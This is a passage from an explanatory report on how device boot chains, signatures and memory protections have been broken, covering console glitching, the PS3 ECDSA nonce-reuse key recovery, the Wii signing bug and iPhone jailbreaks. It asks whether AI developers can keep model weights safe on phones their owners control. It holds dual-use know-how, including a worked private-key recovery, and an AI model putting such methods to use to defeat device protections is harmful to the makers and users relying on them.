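Forensic firms, which extract evidence from phones for police and other investigators, quickly adopted checkm8. In December 2019, about two months after checkm8's release, Elcomsoft began selling an update that could copy some files from a locked iPhone without the passcode (Elcomsoft, 2019). By September 2022, the company's toolkit could extract data through the start-up code of 76 devices, according to *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official* (Afonin, 2022).

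The passcode still limited what investigators could get. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that without it they can extract only the data that the phone leaves unencrypted because it always needs it. Elcomsoft's *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 beta brings forensically-sound checkm8 extraction* says that the company's product could copy the entire file system and decrypt the stored passwords if the passcode was known or empty. The passcode-based encryption that protects an owner's messages from the police therefore doesn't protect an AI developer's weights from the owner, who knows the passcode.

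Elcomsoft was working on usbliter8 within a month of its release. Paradigm Shift's version could only turn on debugging or start a bare, unencrypted program, so Elcomsoft added the ability to read and write memory on the A12 and to load unsigned software in Apple's usual format. It published the changes on 15 July 2026, hoping that other developers would build on the same version. Other developers can therefore make an exploit more useful after its release.

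Twelve days later, Chawake (2026) reported in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that a lawsuit had accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets and that a judge had ordered the exploit taken offline. By then the code had been public for more than five weeks, and a court order can't delete copies other people have made. The iOS 27 experiment followed in August.

Some attackers may have had these methods long before the public did. TechCrunch thought it likely that Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics, two large forensic firms, already had techniques similar to usbliter8, and Trail of Bits had suspected that Cellebrite already had one similar to checkm8. Neither source offered direct evidence. Companies that earn money from a secret way into phones have little reason to publish it, so somebody may have found each flaw before the date in the table.

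### New chips as the only repair

Temkin proposed no fix for consoles that Nintendo had already sold. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) explains that the Tegra boot ROM accepts small corrections in the factory, so the maker could protect new units. But the factory permanently blocks further corrections before a device leaves. Allowing corrections after that would help with later repairs, but it might also let attackers rewrite the first program the chip runs.

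When the checkm8 exploit came out, Apple had already removed the flaw from the A12 chip but was still selling the iPhone 8, which has the older A11. Trail of Bits doubted that Apple would produce a corrected A11, since it had never released a corrected iPhone 4 after limera1n. The firm urged journalists, activists and politicians to buy a phone with an A12 or later chip. Anyone who followed that advice in 2019 by buying an iPhone XS or 11 had a phone that usbliter8 exposed less than seven years later.

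Paradigm Shift now gives much the same advice, which is to move to newer hardware. The A14 and later chips appear to be free of this flaw, though they may have others that nobody has published. Many people will keep their older phones anyway. The iPhone 11 runs iOS 26 and, according to TechSpot, Apple will support it in iOS 27, so its owners will keep getting security updates that can't repair the boot ROM.

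An AI developer whose app supports every iPhone with current software would therefore have copies of the model on phones that their owners can take over at start-up. The developer could program the app not to run on phones with an A13 chip. But the app would have to rely on the operating system to identify the chip, and an owner who controls the operating system can make it report a different one.

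## Physical attacks that make a correct check fail

The USB exploits against boot ROMs all depended on a design mistake in the code or the chip, but an owner who tampers with the hardware may not need one. A signature check works only if its secrets stay inside the chip and the processor carries out every instruction as written, and someone holding the device can interfere with both.

The simplest physical attack is to connect wires to the circuit board and read the data passing between chips. A chip also leaks information through side channels such as its power draw, which varies slightly with the data it is handling. An attacker who takes enough measurements can recover a secret key, or at least tell which part of a program is running. In fault injection, or glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's voltage, clock or reset line so that it skips or corrupts an instruction.

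Glitching is older than signed game software. Prado's *Breaking the console* describes how makers of unlicensed cartridges for Nintendo's 1985 NES console used a voltage spike to disable its lockout chip before the chip could reset the machine. The Xbox is the best example of the later history, because Microsoft redesigned the console after each break and hackers then had to find another way in.

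### Reading a key off the first Xbox

The first Xbox, released in 2001, started from 512 bytes of code that Microsoft had hidden inside a support chip. This code held a 128-bit key, which it used to decrypt the next program from an ordinary flash chip. Microsoft also put a decoy in the flash chip, a plausible start-up program with the wrong key. Huang (2002), in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, says the decoy confused him at first. He then found that the console still started after he overwrote the decoy's first instruction, so the real start-up program had to be somewhere else.

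Reading the code directly from the chip would have required an electron microscope. But the main processor was a separate chip, so the hidden code had to cross the circuit board every time the console started. Microsoft had left it unencrypted, assuming the connection was too fast to tap.

Huang looked for the easiest connection to tap. The memory had 128 data lines, too many to tap at once, but the link between the two support chips had only ten signals, which ran across the board in a row. Commercial equipment for reading this kind of link cost more than $25,000. Huang designed his own adapter board for around $50 and connected it to a programmable chip left over from his thesis work. The job took three weeks of his spare time, including five days waiting for the board to arrive.

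The recording didn't show which bytes were the key, so he tried each run of 16 consecutive bytes and checked the statistics of the output to see which one worked.

Finding a single key did so much damage because the Xbox used a symmetric cipher, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, so anyone who could decrypt Microsoft's start-up software could also encrypt a replacement. The console's only test of the decrypted program was whether a particular 32-bit number appeared near the end. Every Xbox had the same key, so three weeks' work on one console was enough to break the protection on all of them.

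Huang recommended a public-key signature instead, because a console that holds only the public key contains no signing secret to steal. He doubted that the code for checking one would fit in 512 bytes. He also pointed out that a signature would not stop anyone from reading the operating system off the wires. It would not stop anyone from reading an AI model's weights that way either. Encrypting the traffic would, but Huang estimated that it would have raised the power needed to drive the Xbox's link more than tenfold, since an encrypted link is busy all the time and this one was idle for over 90% of it.

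Microsoft also weakened the lock by putting test points for every pin of the flash chip on the back of the board, so that factory workers could find faults quickly. An owner could press a set of contacts against these points and rewrite the chip without soldering. Huang suggested spraying the board with a protective coating, though this would also have made legitimate repairs harder.

Hackers did not need the key. Another hacker told Huang that the hidden code carried out set-up commands from the flash chip before checking anything, and that altered commands could send the processor straight to unsigned code. Schneier (2005), in *Xbox Security*, linked to an article that counted three bugs in the 512 bytes. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, complain that research on detecting tampered circuit boards often cites console modchips, the small add-on chips that defeat a lock,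 but rarely discusses implementation errors and security architecture. The first Xbox supports their complaint. A tamper sensor might have detected Huang's adapter, but the console would still have had the same key in every unit and a start-up program that ran unchecked commands.

### The Xbox 360 and a comparison that always matched

Microsoft corrected most of this in the Xbox 360. The boot ROM was inside the main processor and checked a public-key signature on the next program. The processor also used hashes to check its encrypted working memory, and it changed the encryption key at every start. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, the hackers' own account, says software attacks mostly didn't work. Two early versions of the system had a serious flaw in the hypervisor, the small program with final control over what may run, but Microsoft blocked those versions with an update.

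In 2011 two hackers, GliGli and Tiros, found another way in. They slowed the processor down and sent a very short pulse along its reset line, which made it produce errors instead of restarting. They timed the pulse for the moment when the console compared the hash of the next program with the hash it expected. If the pulse was timed well, the comparison returned a match for any program. The console still calculated the program's hash correctly, but because the comparison failed, the hackers didn't need to forge a signature or find a second file with the same hash.

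Giller (2015), in *Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks*, lists the usual targets as authentication checks, bounds checks, and memory reads and writes. Authentication checks are attractive because even a mathematically complex one ends in a yes or a no, and the attacker only has to change that result.

The hackers also had to get past encryption, because each console encrypted the next program with a key of its own. The cipher combined the program, p, with a stream of random-looking bits, k, to give the encrypted version, c. The operation was exclusive-or, written ⊕, which cancels itself out when applied twice:

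c = p ⊕ k, and therefore k = c ⊕ p

The hackers could read the encrypted program from the flash chip. They guessed the first few bytes of the unencrypted version from older consoles, since Microsoft used much the same program on all of them. Comparing the two gave them enough of the keystream to encrypt a few bytes of their own code, which then read out the console's key. Giving each console a separate key did little to prevent this because the program varied so little. A hash check normally catches this kind of tampering, but the hackers had already disabled it.

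The pulse worked about 25% of the time, so an owner needed about four tries on average. An unmodified console stops after five failed starts, but the chip that counted them didn't check the signature on its own firmware, so the hackers changed that firmware to keep trying. Microsoft couldn't fix the problem with an update and changed the hardware in later units.

The attack also became easier over time, though the last version of the console was immune to it. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* recounts that for almost six years the standard method could take several minutes to start the console. Modchips sold so well that the original version of their main component ran out, and some Chinese manufacturers hid a different version under a plastic imitation of the original. Around 2021 somebody posted detailed diagrams of the newer circuit boards. Hobbyists used them to find a way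 to slow the processor by a factor of 640, which made the attack far easier to time, and most of the newer consoles then started immediately. They later moved the attack into the chip that controls the console's power and fans, so owners no longer needed a modchip.

In October 2026 a developer called Grimdoomer released an attack on the Xbox 360 that needs only software and survives restarts. For about 15 years before that, practical attacks on the console had needed hardware work. *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026) reports that the new method gets around the hypervisor by exploiting the delays of a mechanical hard drive.

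### What Microsoft built for the Xbox One

Chen moved to Xbox security in 2011, the year of the reset glitch, and worked with the chip maker AMD on the next console, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*. The team used a $600 limit, which 3mdeb reported from his 2019 talk, to decide which attackers to ignore. Someone with the equipment that chip manufacturers use to examine their own products can get through almost any defence, but that equipment costs thousands of dollars, and the team assumed that people who wanted free games wouldn't buy it.

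Start-up on the Xbox One begins in a small security processor whose boot ROM contains only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Each key is available only during the stage that needs it, then becomes unavailable until the next start. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the talk that announced the break, explains that Microsoft could replace everything above the boot ROM, and that breaking one version of the software didn't let an attacker decrypt the next. A lasting break therefore had to defeat the boot ROM itself.

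Hackers had timed the pulse on the Xbox 360 using signals that showed how far the console's start-up had got. Microsoft expected similar attacks on the Xbox One, so it left those signals out and made the boot ROM pause for random lengths of time. If a pause can put the target instruction in any of 100 positions, a pulse sent at a fixed time after power-on will hit it about once in 100 tries.

Other defences were there in case a glitch caused a fault anyway. The hardware used error-correcting codes to catch corrupted instructions. mike_hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News who wrote up the 2026 talk, adds that the code kept a running hash of the steps it had completed, to detect if one was skipped. Sensitive parts of the start-up ran with restricted access to memory, so that a fault in one would not expose the rest. mike_hearn also says that the code had no bugs, which is hard to prove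 of any program, but the attack that finally worked didn't rely on a bug.

### Two glitches in one start

Markus Gaasedelen presented his attack, called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. TechSpot reports that he used the power supply because he found nothing he could exploit in the reset line. He made the voltage collapse for a tiny fraction of a second, and had to time each collapse precisely because an error of a nanosecond could crash the console.

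With the status signals gone, he needed side channels to work out when to glitch the chip. He recorded its power use, its reading of the fuses and the activity on its other pins, and looked for events that reliably came shortly before his targets. Timing a glitch from a nearby event avoids much of the uncertainty that earlier random pauses add. People who glitch chips often already have most of the equipment for this. According to the abstract of a Chaos Communication Congress talk on glitching Sony's PlayStation Vita, the same set-up could do side-channel analysis with a few modifications.

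Bliss required two glitches during one start-up. The first made the processor skip the loop that sets up memory protection, which removed the barriers between the parts of the start-up code. The second came while the boot ROM was copying the next program's header from flash storage. An owner can write anything into that storage, which is normally harmless because the signature check comes afterwards. The glitch corrupted the copying so that some of the owner's data ended up where the processor keeps the address of its next instruction. The processor then jumped to code that Gaasedelen had placed in the header, before checking any signature.

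Semiconductor Engineering puts the success rate of each glitch at about 1%. Both have to work in the same start, so the chance per try is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If the tries are independent, an attacker will need 1 ÷ 0.0001 = 10,000 of them on average. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success | Time at one try per second |
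|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 30,000 | 95% | 8 hours 20 minutes |

More than a third of attackers would still not have succeeded after 10,000 tries, the average number needed. The last column uses the speed of the best Xbox 360 method, which Positive Labs measured at about one try per second, and the Xbox One may well be slower. Real tries also aren't quite independent. A badly timed glitch might never work however often the attacker repeats it, and a chip can behave differently as it warms up.

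These odds apply only once somebody has found the right settings. Gaasedelen needed campaigns of roughly 100,000 to several million restarts to find them. A machine can do this unattended, so the attacker mainly needs patience. Still, a designer has good reason to make an attacker succeed twice. If a single glitch with a 1% chance had been enough, the attack would have taken 100 tries on average. Requiring a third such glitch would have raised the average to a million, or more than eleven days at one try per second.

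### How well the lock did

Bliss lets an attacker run unsigned code at every level of the consoles it affects and decrypt firmware and games, and no update can stop it. The consoles' security failed by the strictest standard, which is that nobody ever breaks it.

The result looks much better when measured against the $600 limit. Bliss works only on the original 2013 model, and Pure Xbox calls it very difficult to pull off and not something just any owner would want to try. Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One's Boot ROM* mentions soldering on a microcontroller and removing capacitors, and each additional console would need the same work. In 2026, few people would go to that trouble for games on a 12-year-old machine. If Microsoft wanted the boot ROM to protect sales during the console's commercial life, it succeeded.

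Good engineering is only part of the reason for the 12 years. Microsoft also let owners run their own programs on the Xbox One in an official developer mode, which removed one of the main reasons for attacking it. The figure applies only to the boot ROM. Prado notes that in 2024 hackers published an exploit for the kernel of one of the console's operating systems, a kind of flaw Microsoft could repair with an update.

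The cost limit also assumes that each owner pays the full cost of a break. According to mike_hearn, somebody had to read the boot ROM's code visually from the chip under an electron microscope, the kind of expense the team expected to deter attackers. But nobody has to repeat that work, or most of Gaasedelen's research. A later attacker needs a cheap microcontroller, some soldering skill and perhaps a fresh round of tuning, which could already cost less than $600. mike_hearn thinks someone could turn Bliss into a modchip, although the console might take a while to start. Later versions of the attack may also be easier to use than the first, as happened with the Xbox 360 glitch.

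Microsoft had strengthened the hardware by then. The slides for *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) list glitch protection as a feature of the Xbox One X, and Bliss doesn't work on that model or on the One S. Nobody has publicly shown a different glitch that does, perhaps because the protection is good or because few people have tried. Voltage glitches have worked on newer and more valuable targets, including server processors and Tesla's driving computer.

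The odds of 1 in 10,000 protect an AI developer less than they protect Microsoft. Someone who wants to play a game won't wait three hours for the console to start, but someone running an altered model on a machine that stays on for months might accept that wait, since the attack has to succeed only once per restart.

How much one successful attack exposes depends on which secrets the device holds. 3mdeb describes a global key in the Xbox One, shared by every console, that is available only while the boot ROM is running. An attacker who takes over at that point can get the console's secrets before they disappear, and the shared key is useful well beyond that console. Microsoft's private signing key was never in the console, so an owner who has broken one Xbox One still can't sign software that other consoles will accept.

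## Leaked keys and badly made signatures

Sony never put its private signing key in the PlayStation 3 either, yet in 2010 hackers worked it out from the signatures on Sony's own software. Depending on what a leaked key does, it can open every device of a model or be a fairly minor setback for the maker, and news reports often get this wrong.

### Signing keys and decryption keys

A signing key is the private key a maker uses to approve software. Anyone who has it can make software that every device relying on that key will accept, but the devices never need a copy.

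A decryption key turns encrypted firmware back into readable code. Makers usually encrypt firmware with a symmetric cipher, and each device needs a copy of the key to start up. The maker therefore has to give the key to the people it wants to keep it from. In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, Schneier (2021) recalls that he and Adam Shostack wrote about this problem in smart cards in 1999.

Someone with a decryption key can read the firmware and encrypt an altered version, but a device that checks signatures will reject the altered version. The first Xbox's key was enough to replace the start-up program only because Microsoft had not signed it.

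Reading the firmware still helps an attacker look for flaws. fail0verflow's *PS4 Aux Hax 5* describes an attack on the processing unit of PlayStation VR, a headset for the PlayStation 4. The unit's protected software had a command that would decrypt other programs and put the result where unprotected software could read it. The group used further flaws to read the security processor's permanent code, then found a mistake in the signature check.

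The check kept only the last 16 bits of the data's length, which can't represent a number above 65,535. If a file had 70,000 bytes to check, the processor checked only the first 4,464 (70,000 − 65,536). An attacker could change everything after that and keep the original signature. The headset's firmware included files long enough for this to work.

Some devices also hold a private key. The Wii signed saved games with one, and hackers who extracted it could sign any saved game. Phones have similar keys for remote attestation, and some have leaked. Someone with such a key can pass off data as coming from a genuine device but can't sign software as the maker.

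### The number Sony used more than once

The PlayStation 3 decrypted and checked its software in an isolated part of the processor, which other programs couldn't read. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), the slides for a talk by fail0verflow that December, explains how the group got in. One of the isolated programs copied a list of withdrawn software into its own memory and used the length given in the list, so a list with a false length could overwrite the program's code.

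This gave the group the decryption keys. The group said the flaw was enough to break the chain of trust on every console sold by then. But it could not sign software as Sony until it looked at how Sony had made its signatures.

Sony used ECDSA, a common signature method based on elliptic curves. All the arithmetic is modulo a large public number n, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. To sign a file, the maker needs its hash z, the private key d, and a secret random number k that it must never use again. It calculates r from k and some public values, and then calculates s:

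s = (z + r·d) ÷ k (mod n)

The signature is the pair (r, s), which the maker sends out with the file. An attacker knows z, r and s but not k or d, and one equation isn't enough to find two unknowns. A second signature gives the attacker another equation, but also another unknown if the maker has picked a new k.

Sony used the same k again. Because r depends only on k and public values, both signatures had the same r, so anyone who compared them could spot the mistake. The two equations now had only two unknowns:

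s₁ = (z₁ + r·d) ÷ k (mod n)

s₂ = (z₂ + r·d) ÷ k (mod n)

Subtracting the second from the first removes the private key and leaves s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ k. Rearranging that gives k, and putting k back into the first equation gives d:

k = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ (s₁ − s₂) (mod n)

d = (s₁·k − z₁) ÷ r (mod n)

As an example with small numbers, suppose n = 23 and two files have the hashes z₁ = 10 and z₂ = 3. Their signatures share r = 4 and have s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 20.

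The difference between the hashes is 7. The difference between the s values is 3 − 20 = −17, which is 6 modulo 23. Dividing by 6 modulo 23 means multiplying by 4, because 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1. So k = 7 × 4 = 28, which is 5 modulo 23.

The private key d is s₁·k − z₁ divided by 4. Here s₁·k − z₁ = 3 × 5 − 10 = 5. Dividing by 4 means multiplying by 6, for the same reason as before, so d = 5 × 6 = 30, which reduces to 7.

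The attacker can now sign a file that Sony has never seen. If its hash is 12, reusing k = 5 gives s = (12 + 4 × 7) ÷ 5 = 8, and the signature (4, 8) passes the check. In a real system n is dozens of digits long, so nobody could guess d, but a computer can do this arithmetic almost instantly.

The group's slide about Sony's code showed a joke from the web comic xkcd, a "random number" function that always returns 4, according to flyingpenguin's *PlayStation 3 Hacked*. In a newsgroup exchange, Grieu and Desperrier (2011) discussed the same error and passed on a comment that each of Sony's keys seemed to have its own fixed number. The hackers' own signing code for the Homebrew Channel, a Wii program that runs unlicensed software, fetched a new random number for each signature and stopped if it couldn't get one.

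Within days George Hotz, who had released limera1n earlier that year, published the console's root key. Sony later took him to court. Anyone could use the key to make code look as if Sony had signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). fail0verflow's slides list the program that started the other isolated programs as one Sony couldn't update, so Sony couldn't make it reject the exposed key.

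Attackers could get this key from the signatures Sony had put on every console, without breaking into its offices. Modern signing software can avoid the mistake by calculating k from the private key and the file's hash, so that different files get different values of k even if the random number generator fails. NIST's current standard allows this.

### A Wii check that stopped too early

On the Wii, forgers didn't need Nintendo's signing key because the code that checked signatures had a bug, but they first had to read the system software. marcan and bushing (2008) recount in *Console Hacking 2008* that the console left most of its memory uncleared when it switched to a mode for older GameCube games. They read all of it by interfering with the memory chip's address lines, and found the system software and keys.

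Nintendo used RSA, an older signature method. The console takes the signature m, raises it to a public power e, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number n:

c = mᵉ mod n

If the signature is genuine, c consists of fixed filler followed by the 20-byte hash of the signed data. The console should check the filler and compare all 20 bytes with a hash it calculates itself. Nintendo's code ignored the filler and used a function meant for text to compare the hashes.

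In the programming language C, a zero byte marks the end of a piece of text. If both hashes start with a zero byte, the function treats them as empty text and reports a match without comparing the other 19 bytes.

A forger could easily arrange this. A signature of all zeros gives c = 0 whatever the key is, because zero raised to any power is zero. The hash that the console takes from the signature is therefore all zeros. The forger then changes unused bytes in the data until the data's hash also starts with a zero byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so this takes 256 tries on average.

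WiiBrew's *Signing bug* says a computer can do this in milliseconds. If the console had compared all 20 bytes, the same trick would have taken about 2¹⁶⁰ tries, far more than any computer could make.

WiiBrew suggests that the programmers may have confused two functions. The iQue Player, an earlier Nintendo console sold in China, had a version of the text function that compared every byte, so the mistake would have been harmless there.

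Hackers first showed unsigned code running on the Wii in December 2007. Nintendo released a fix in March 2008 that marcan and bushing call nearly useless, and in October it released another that covered almost all of the system software. But the bug was also in the second program the console runs at start-up. The console checks that program against a hash burned in at the factory, so Nintendo couldn't replace it on consoles it had already sold. In its 2010 talk, fail0verflow said that 30 million of the 73 million Wiis had the faulty start-up code.

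### What leaked from the PlayStation 5

On 31 December 2025, somebody published keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM. The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), which much of the press relied on, called the leak a hardware-level vulnerability that Sony could not patch on existing consoles.

Several outlets then muddled what the keys do. TechSpot reported that they verify the bootloader's signature. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* said much the same, but added that hackers could use them to decrypt the bootloader. Harper, in *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak*, rightly said that the keys decrypt the bootloader, but also said that this lets hackers control what the console runs.

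They are decryption keys. The key that verifies a signature is public, so publishing it would do Sony no harm.

Reporters had made the same mistake in November 2021, when fail0verflow announced that it had obtained the console's symmetric root keys. Orland first wrote in *Hacking group says it has found encryption keys* that hackers could use the keys to sign their own software, then corrected the article to say that signing requires a separate private key, which probably isn't on the console. The group said Sony couldn't easily replace the symmetric keys, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Hacking group claims to have hit a major PS5 milestone*.

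The keys published in 2025 are built into the chip, so Sony can't change them on consoles it has already sold. But to run unsigned code, an attacker still has to find a flaw in the software.

Harper expected custom firmware "soon enough". The next big public jailbreak, Relapse, came nine months later. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported that it could run the latest games. According to Antipov's *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель* (2026), Relapse used flaws in the browser and the kernel and worked on firmware versions 7.00 to 13.60.

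A separate project called Byepervisor Reborn got past the hypervisor through a flaw that appears when the console wakes from rest mode (Matteo, 2026, *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif*). Sony closed these routes in versions 14.00 and 14.10. On 19 October 2026, less than three weeks after 14.10 came out, a developer showed a hidden settings menu on a console running it. Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, described this as an apparent kernel exploit, and the developer had not published the method.

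Neither TechSpot nor Antipov mentions the leaked keys in connection with Relapse. Someone may have used the keys to study the console while developing it. But people who could sign software as Sony would have had little reason to look for flaws in a browser, and Sony would have found it much harder to block them with an update.

Sony can tolerate strangers reading its firmware, but if an AI developer ships encrypted weights, a leaked decryption key could expose the model itself. A leaked signing key would not reveal the weights.

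### Keys that companies lose

A company can also lose control of a signing key without making a mathematical mistake. In 2022 a breach at LCFC, which builds laptops for Lenovo, put 6 GB of source code, tools and other firmware files online along with several private keys, according to slides from RSAC (2025), a security conference. Some of the keys were for Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking the first firmware a PC runs. Researchers found that devices from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel relied on the leaked keys, so a breach at one manufacturer weakened other companies' products.

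Slides from UEFI DevCon (2025), a conference for firmware developers, describe a possible leak of Boot Guard keys from Clevo, another laptop maker. Thierry Laurion told the security firm Binarly about it in March 2025. The private keys were in a firmware update package, alongside user manuals and Clevo's internal tools, so the leak may not have involved a break-in. The slides also list a 2023 data breach at the PC maker MSI.

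An AI developer would have to protect its signing key from its own staff and contractors as well as from outsiders. It could keep the key in a hardware module that signs files without revealing the key, though someone with access to the module might still use it to sign the wrong file.

A maker can also prepare for a leak by building several public keys into each device and retiring one if its private key leaks. This works only if the maker stores the spare private keys separately, so that a thief doesn't get them all at once. Spare decryption keys are less useful, because they are all inside the device, and someone who has extracted one can probably extract the rest.

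Retiring a key also requires an update, so devices that stay offline will go on accepting software signed with the leaked key.

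## Taking over a phone after it has started normally

In most iPhone jailbreaks, the phone starts normally and passes every signature check, and the owner then takes control of Apple's software while it is running. These jailbreaks need neither a leaked key nor a flaw in the boot ROM.

Verified boot can't prevent a takeover after startup because it checks only the software the phone loads as it starts. Once iOS is running, it has to handle web pages, photos and messages from strangers, none of which Apple has signed. If the code that opens photos has a flaw, a malformed photo can make it do things its programmers never intended. The software in storage is still what Apple signed, so the phone would pass the check again.

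### From an app to the kernel

A jailbreak usually begins with code running inside an ordinary app. Spyware has to get its code running without the user's help, for example through a flaw in the browser. A jailbreaker has an easier job, because the owner will willingly install an app that contains the exploit.

The app runs in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that blocks its access to other apps' data. MIT's staff point out that even a malicious app that gets through Apple's review can't read the user's text messages or browser history. A sandboxed app can only send certain requests to the operating system. To escape the sandbox, an attacker looks for a flaw in one of the system services that answer those requests. Sometimes the app can reach a flaw in the kernel directly, so the attacker can skip this stage.

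Taking over the kernel is the most valuable step. *Modern iOS Security Features* (Steffin and Classen, 2025) explains that Apple's kernel has traditionally kept all system functions in a single privileged area, so a flaw in any driver could expose everything else. Attackers typically exploit a memory error, such as a use-after-free, to gain free read and write access to the kernel's memory.

The owner still can't install much, because iOS checks the signatures of programs while the phone is running as well as at start-up. The last stage is to switch off this check. On older iPhones the kernel itself did the check, so anyone who controlled the kernel could change it.

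Coruna, a leaked kit for attacking iPhones, has a separate part for each of these obstacles. littlelailo's *Deep dive and technical analysis of the Coruna exploit framework* lists exploits for the browser, the sandbox, the kernel and two of the defences described below. Each works only on certain versions of iOS. The kit has five bypasses for one of those defences, pointer authentication, to cover iOS 13 to 17.2.1. Apple can break such a chain of exploits by fixing any one part in an ordinary update, and the attackers then have to find a replacement.

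### Apple's defences and the attacks they answered

Jailbreaks used to rewrite the kernel's code in memory to remove its checks. Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes a defense against this called Kernel Integrity Protection. iBoot loads the kernel into a reserved area of memory, and once the kernel has set itself up, the memory controller blocks further writes to that area. Another part of the hardware is set to stop code outside the area from running with the kernel's privileges. These settings then lock, so an attacker can't change them by taking over the kernel later. Siguza's *APRR* (2019) traces the hardware behind this protection to the A10, the chip in the iPhone 7.

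Attackers who couldn't add code to the kernel could still reuse the code already there. In return-oriented programming, they overwrite the return addresses on the stack so that the processor runs fragments of existing code in an order they choose. Pointer authentication, which Apple introduced with the A12 in 2018, makes those addresses hard to forge. (The boot ROM apparently didn't use it until the A13, where it slowed down the developers of usbliter8.)

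An address on an iPhone takes up only part of the 64 bits set aside for it. The processor uses the spare bits for a short signature, which it calculates with a secret key and checks before using the address. For a return address, the signature also depends on where the address is stored, so an attacker can't copy a valid one to another place. Ordinary function pointers, which tell a program where to find a piece of code, don't have this protection, so an attacker may be able to swap one signed pointer for another.

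Attackers could also change the kernel's page tables instead of its code. These tables record where each block of a program's memory, called a page, is physically stored, and whether the program may read it, write to it or run it as code. An attacker who controls them can wait until iOS has checked an app's signature, then make the page with the app's code writable and alter the code.

Apple's answer on the A12 to A14 chips was the Page Protection Layer (PPL). The kernel can read the page tables, but to change one it has to call a small, separate body of code that has permission to write to them. Azad (2020), who then looked for security flaws at Google's Project Zero, called PPL "something of a 'kernel inside the kernel'".

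Azad looked for a mistake in PPL's design, found none, and then quickly found an ordinary programming error. A PPL function that removed pages from a program's memory worked correctly only if all the pages it received belonged to the same page table. The kernel normally checked this before calling the function, but an attacker who already controlled the kernel could skip the check. A program could then keep access to a page after PPL had reused it for page tables, and rewrite those tables. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 13.6.

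Azad expected more errors of this kind, because Apple had put a security boundary through code whose parts used to trust one another. He liked the design, but his main doubt was about which real attacks it would stop. Someone who controls the kernel can do a lot of harm without changing any code.

On the A15 and later chips, Apple has replaced PPL with two programs. The Secure Page Table Monitor (SPTM) runs with more privilege than the kernel. It gives each block of physical memory a type, such as page table or app code, and restricts who may change that type and how the block may be used. The Trusted Execution Monitor controls which code may run. It has less privilege than SPTM, so an attacker who breaks it doesn't automatically control the page tables. Steffin and Classen, who worked out much of this by reverse-engineering Apple's software, concluded that taking over the kernel no longer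 immediately gives an attacker the highest level of control.

### Tagging memory to stop the first error

PPL and SPTM limit the damage after an attacker takes over the kernel. Memory Integrity Enforcement is meant to stop the memory errors that make the takeover possible. Apple introduced the feature in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and describes it in *Memory Integrity Enforcement*.

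When a program asks for a piece of memory, the system marks it with a secret tag and gives the program an address that carries the same tag. The processor compares the two tags each time the program uses the address, and blocks the access if they differ. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so the processor blocks a write that runs past the end of one piece into the next. The system also changes the tag when it reuses a piece of memory, which catches a use-after-free because the old address still has the old tag.

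The tags are only four bits long, so there are 16 possible values. A random guess is right about once in 16 tries, but a wrong guess normally crashes the program, so an attacker would much rather learn the tag than guess it. Researchers have shown that attackers can learn the tag on Google's Pixel phones, where it affects how the processor behaves when it runs instructions ahead of time. Apple says it designed its chips so that tags have no such effect.

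Checking tags takes time, so Apple uses them only where faster methods don't give enough protection. iOS already keeps different types of data on separate pages, which are 16 KB each on an iPhone. This makes it hard to use an error in one type of data to corrupt another, but it doesn't protect small items of the same type from each other when they share a page, so Apple uses tags there.

Apple's attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. It tried to adapt exploit chains that spyware makers had used against iPhones to the new protection, but couldn't get any of them to work, even by swapping in new bugs. Apple admits that the protection misses some errors, such as an overflow from one part of an item into another part of the same item, since the whole item has a single tag.

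These were Apple's own tests, and the security firm Calif has since built an exploit that gets past the protection on a Mac. Apple's stated aim was to make attacks much more expensive for companies that sell spyware, not to make iPhones unbreakable. Jailbreakers need the same kinds of flaws and have far less money, so the higher cost probably affects them more.

### Why jailbreaks stopped surviving restarts

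A restart erases the changes a jailbreak made in memory, so an untethered jailbreak must run its exploit again while the phone is starting.

Early jailbreaking tools took over phones by rewriting system files. Evasi0n, a 2013 jailbreak for iOS 6, made the system partition writable and left files there that repeated the attack each time the phone started. The phone still checked its bootloader and kernel, but those checks didn't cover every file on the partition.

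That approach is much harder now. Since iOS 15, Apple has protected the system partition with a signed hash tree, much like Android's, so iOS rejects altered system files. Jailbreak developers could look for another flaw that lets them run code early in the start-up, but that would give them one more exploit to maintain, and most have settled for a jailbreak that the owner has to repeat.

This kind of jailbreak is usually less inconvenient than a tethered one. opa334's *Dopamine*, the project page for a current tool, calls the tool a "rootless semi-untethered jailbreak". Semi-untethered means that the phone restarts without help and works normally, but without the jailbreak. To restore the jailbreak, the owner opens the Dopamine app and runs the exploit again, without needing a computer. The release notes for one update, opa334's *Dopamine 2.4*, warn that installing it will restart the phone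 and that the owner will have to jailbreak again.

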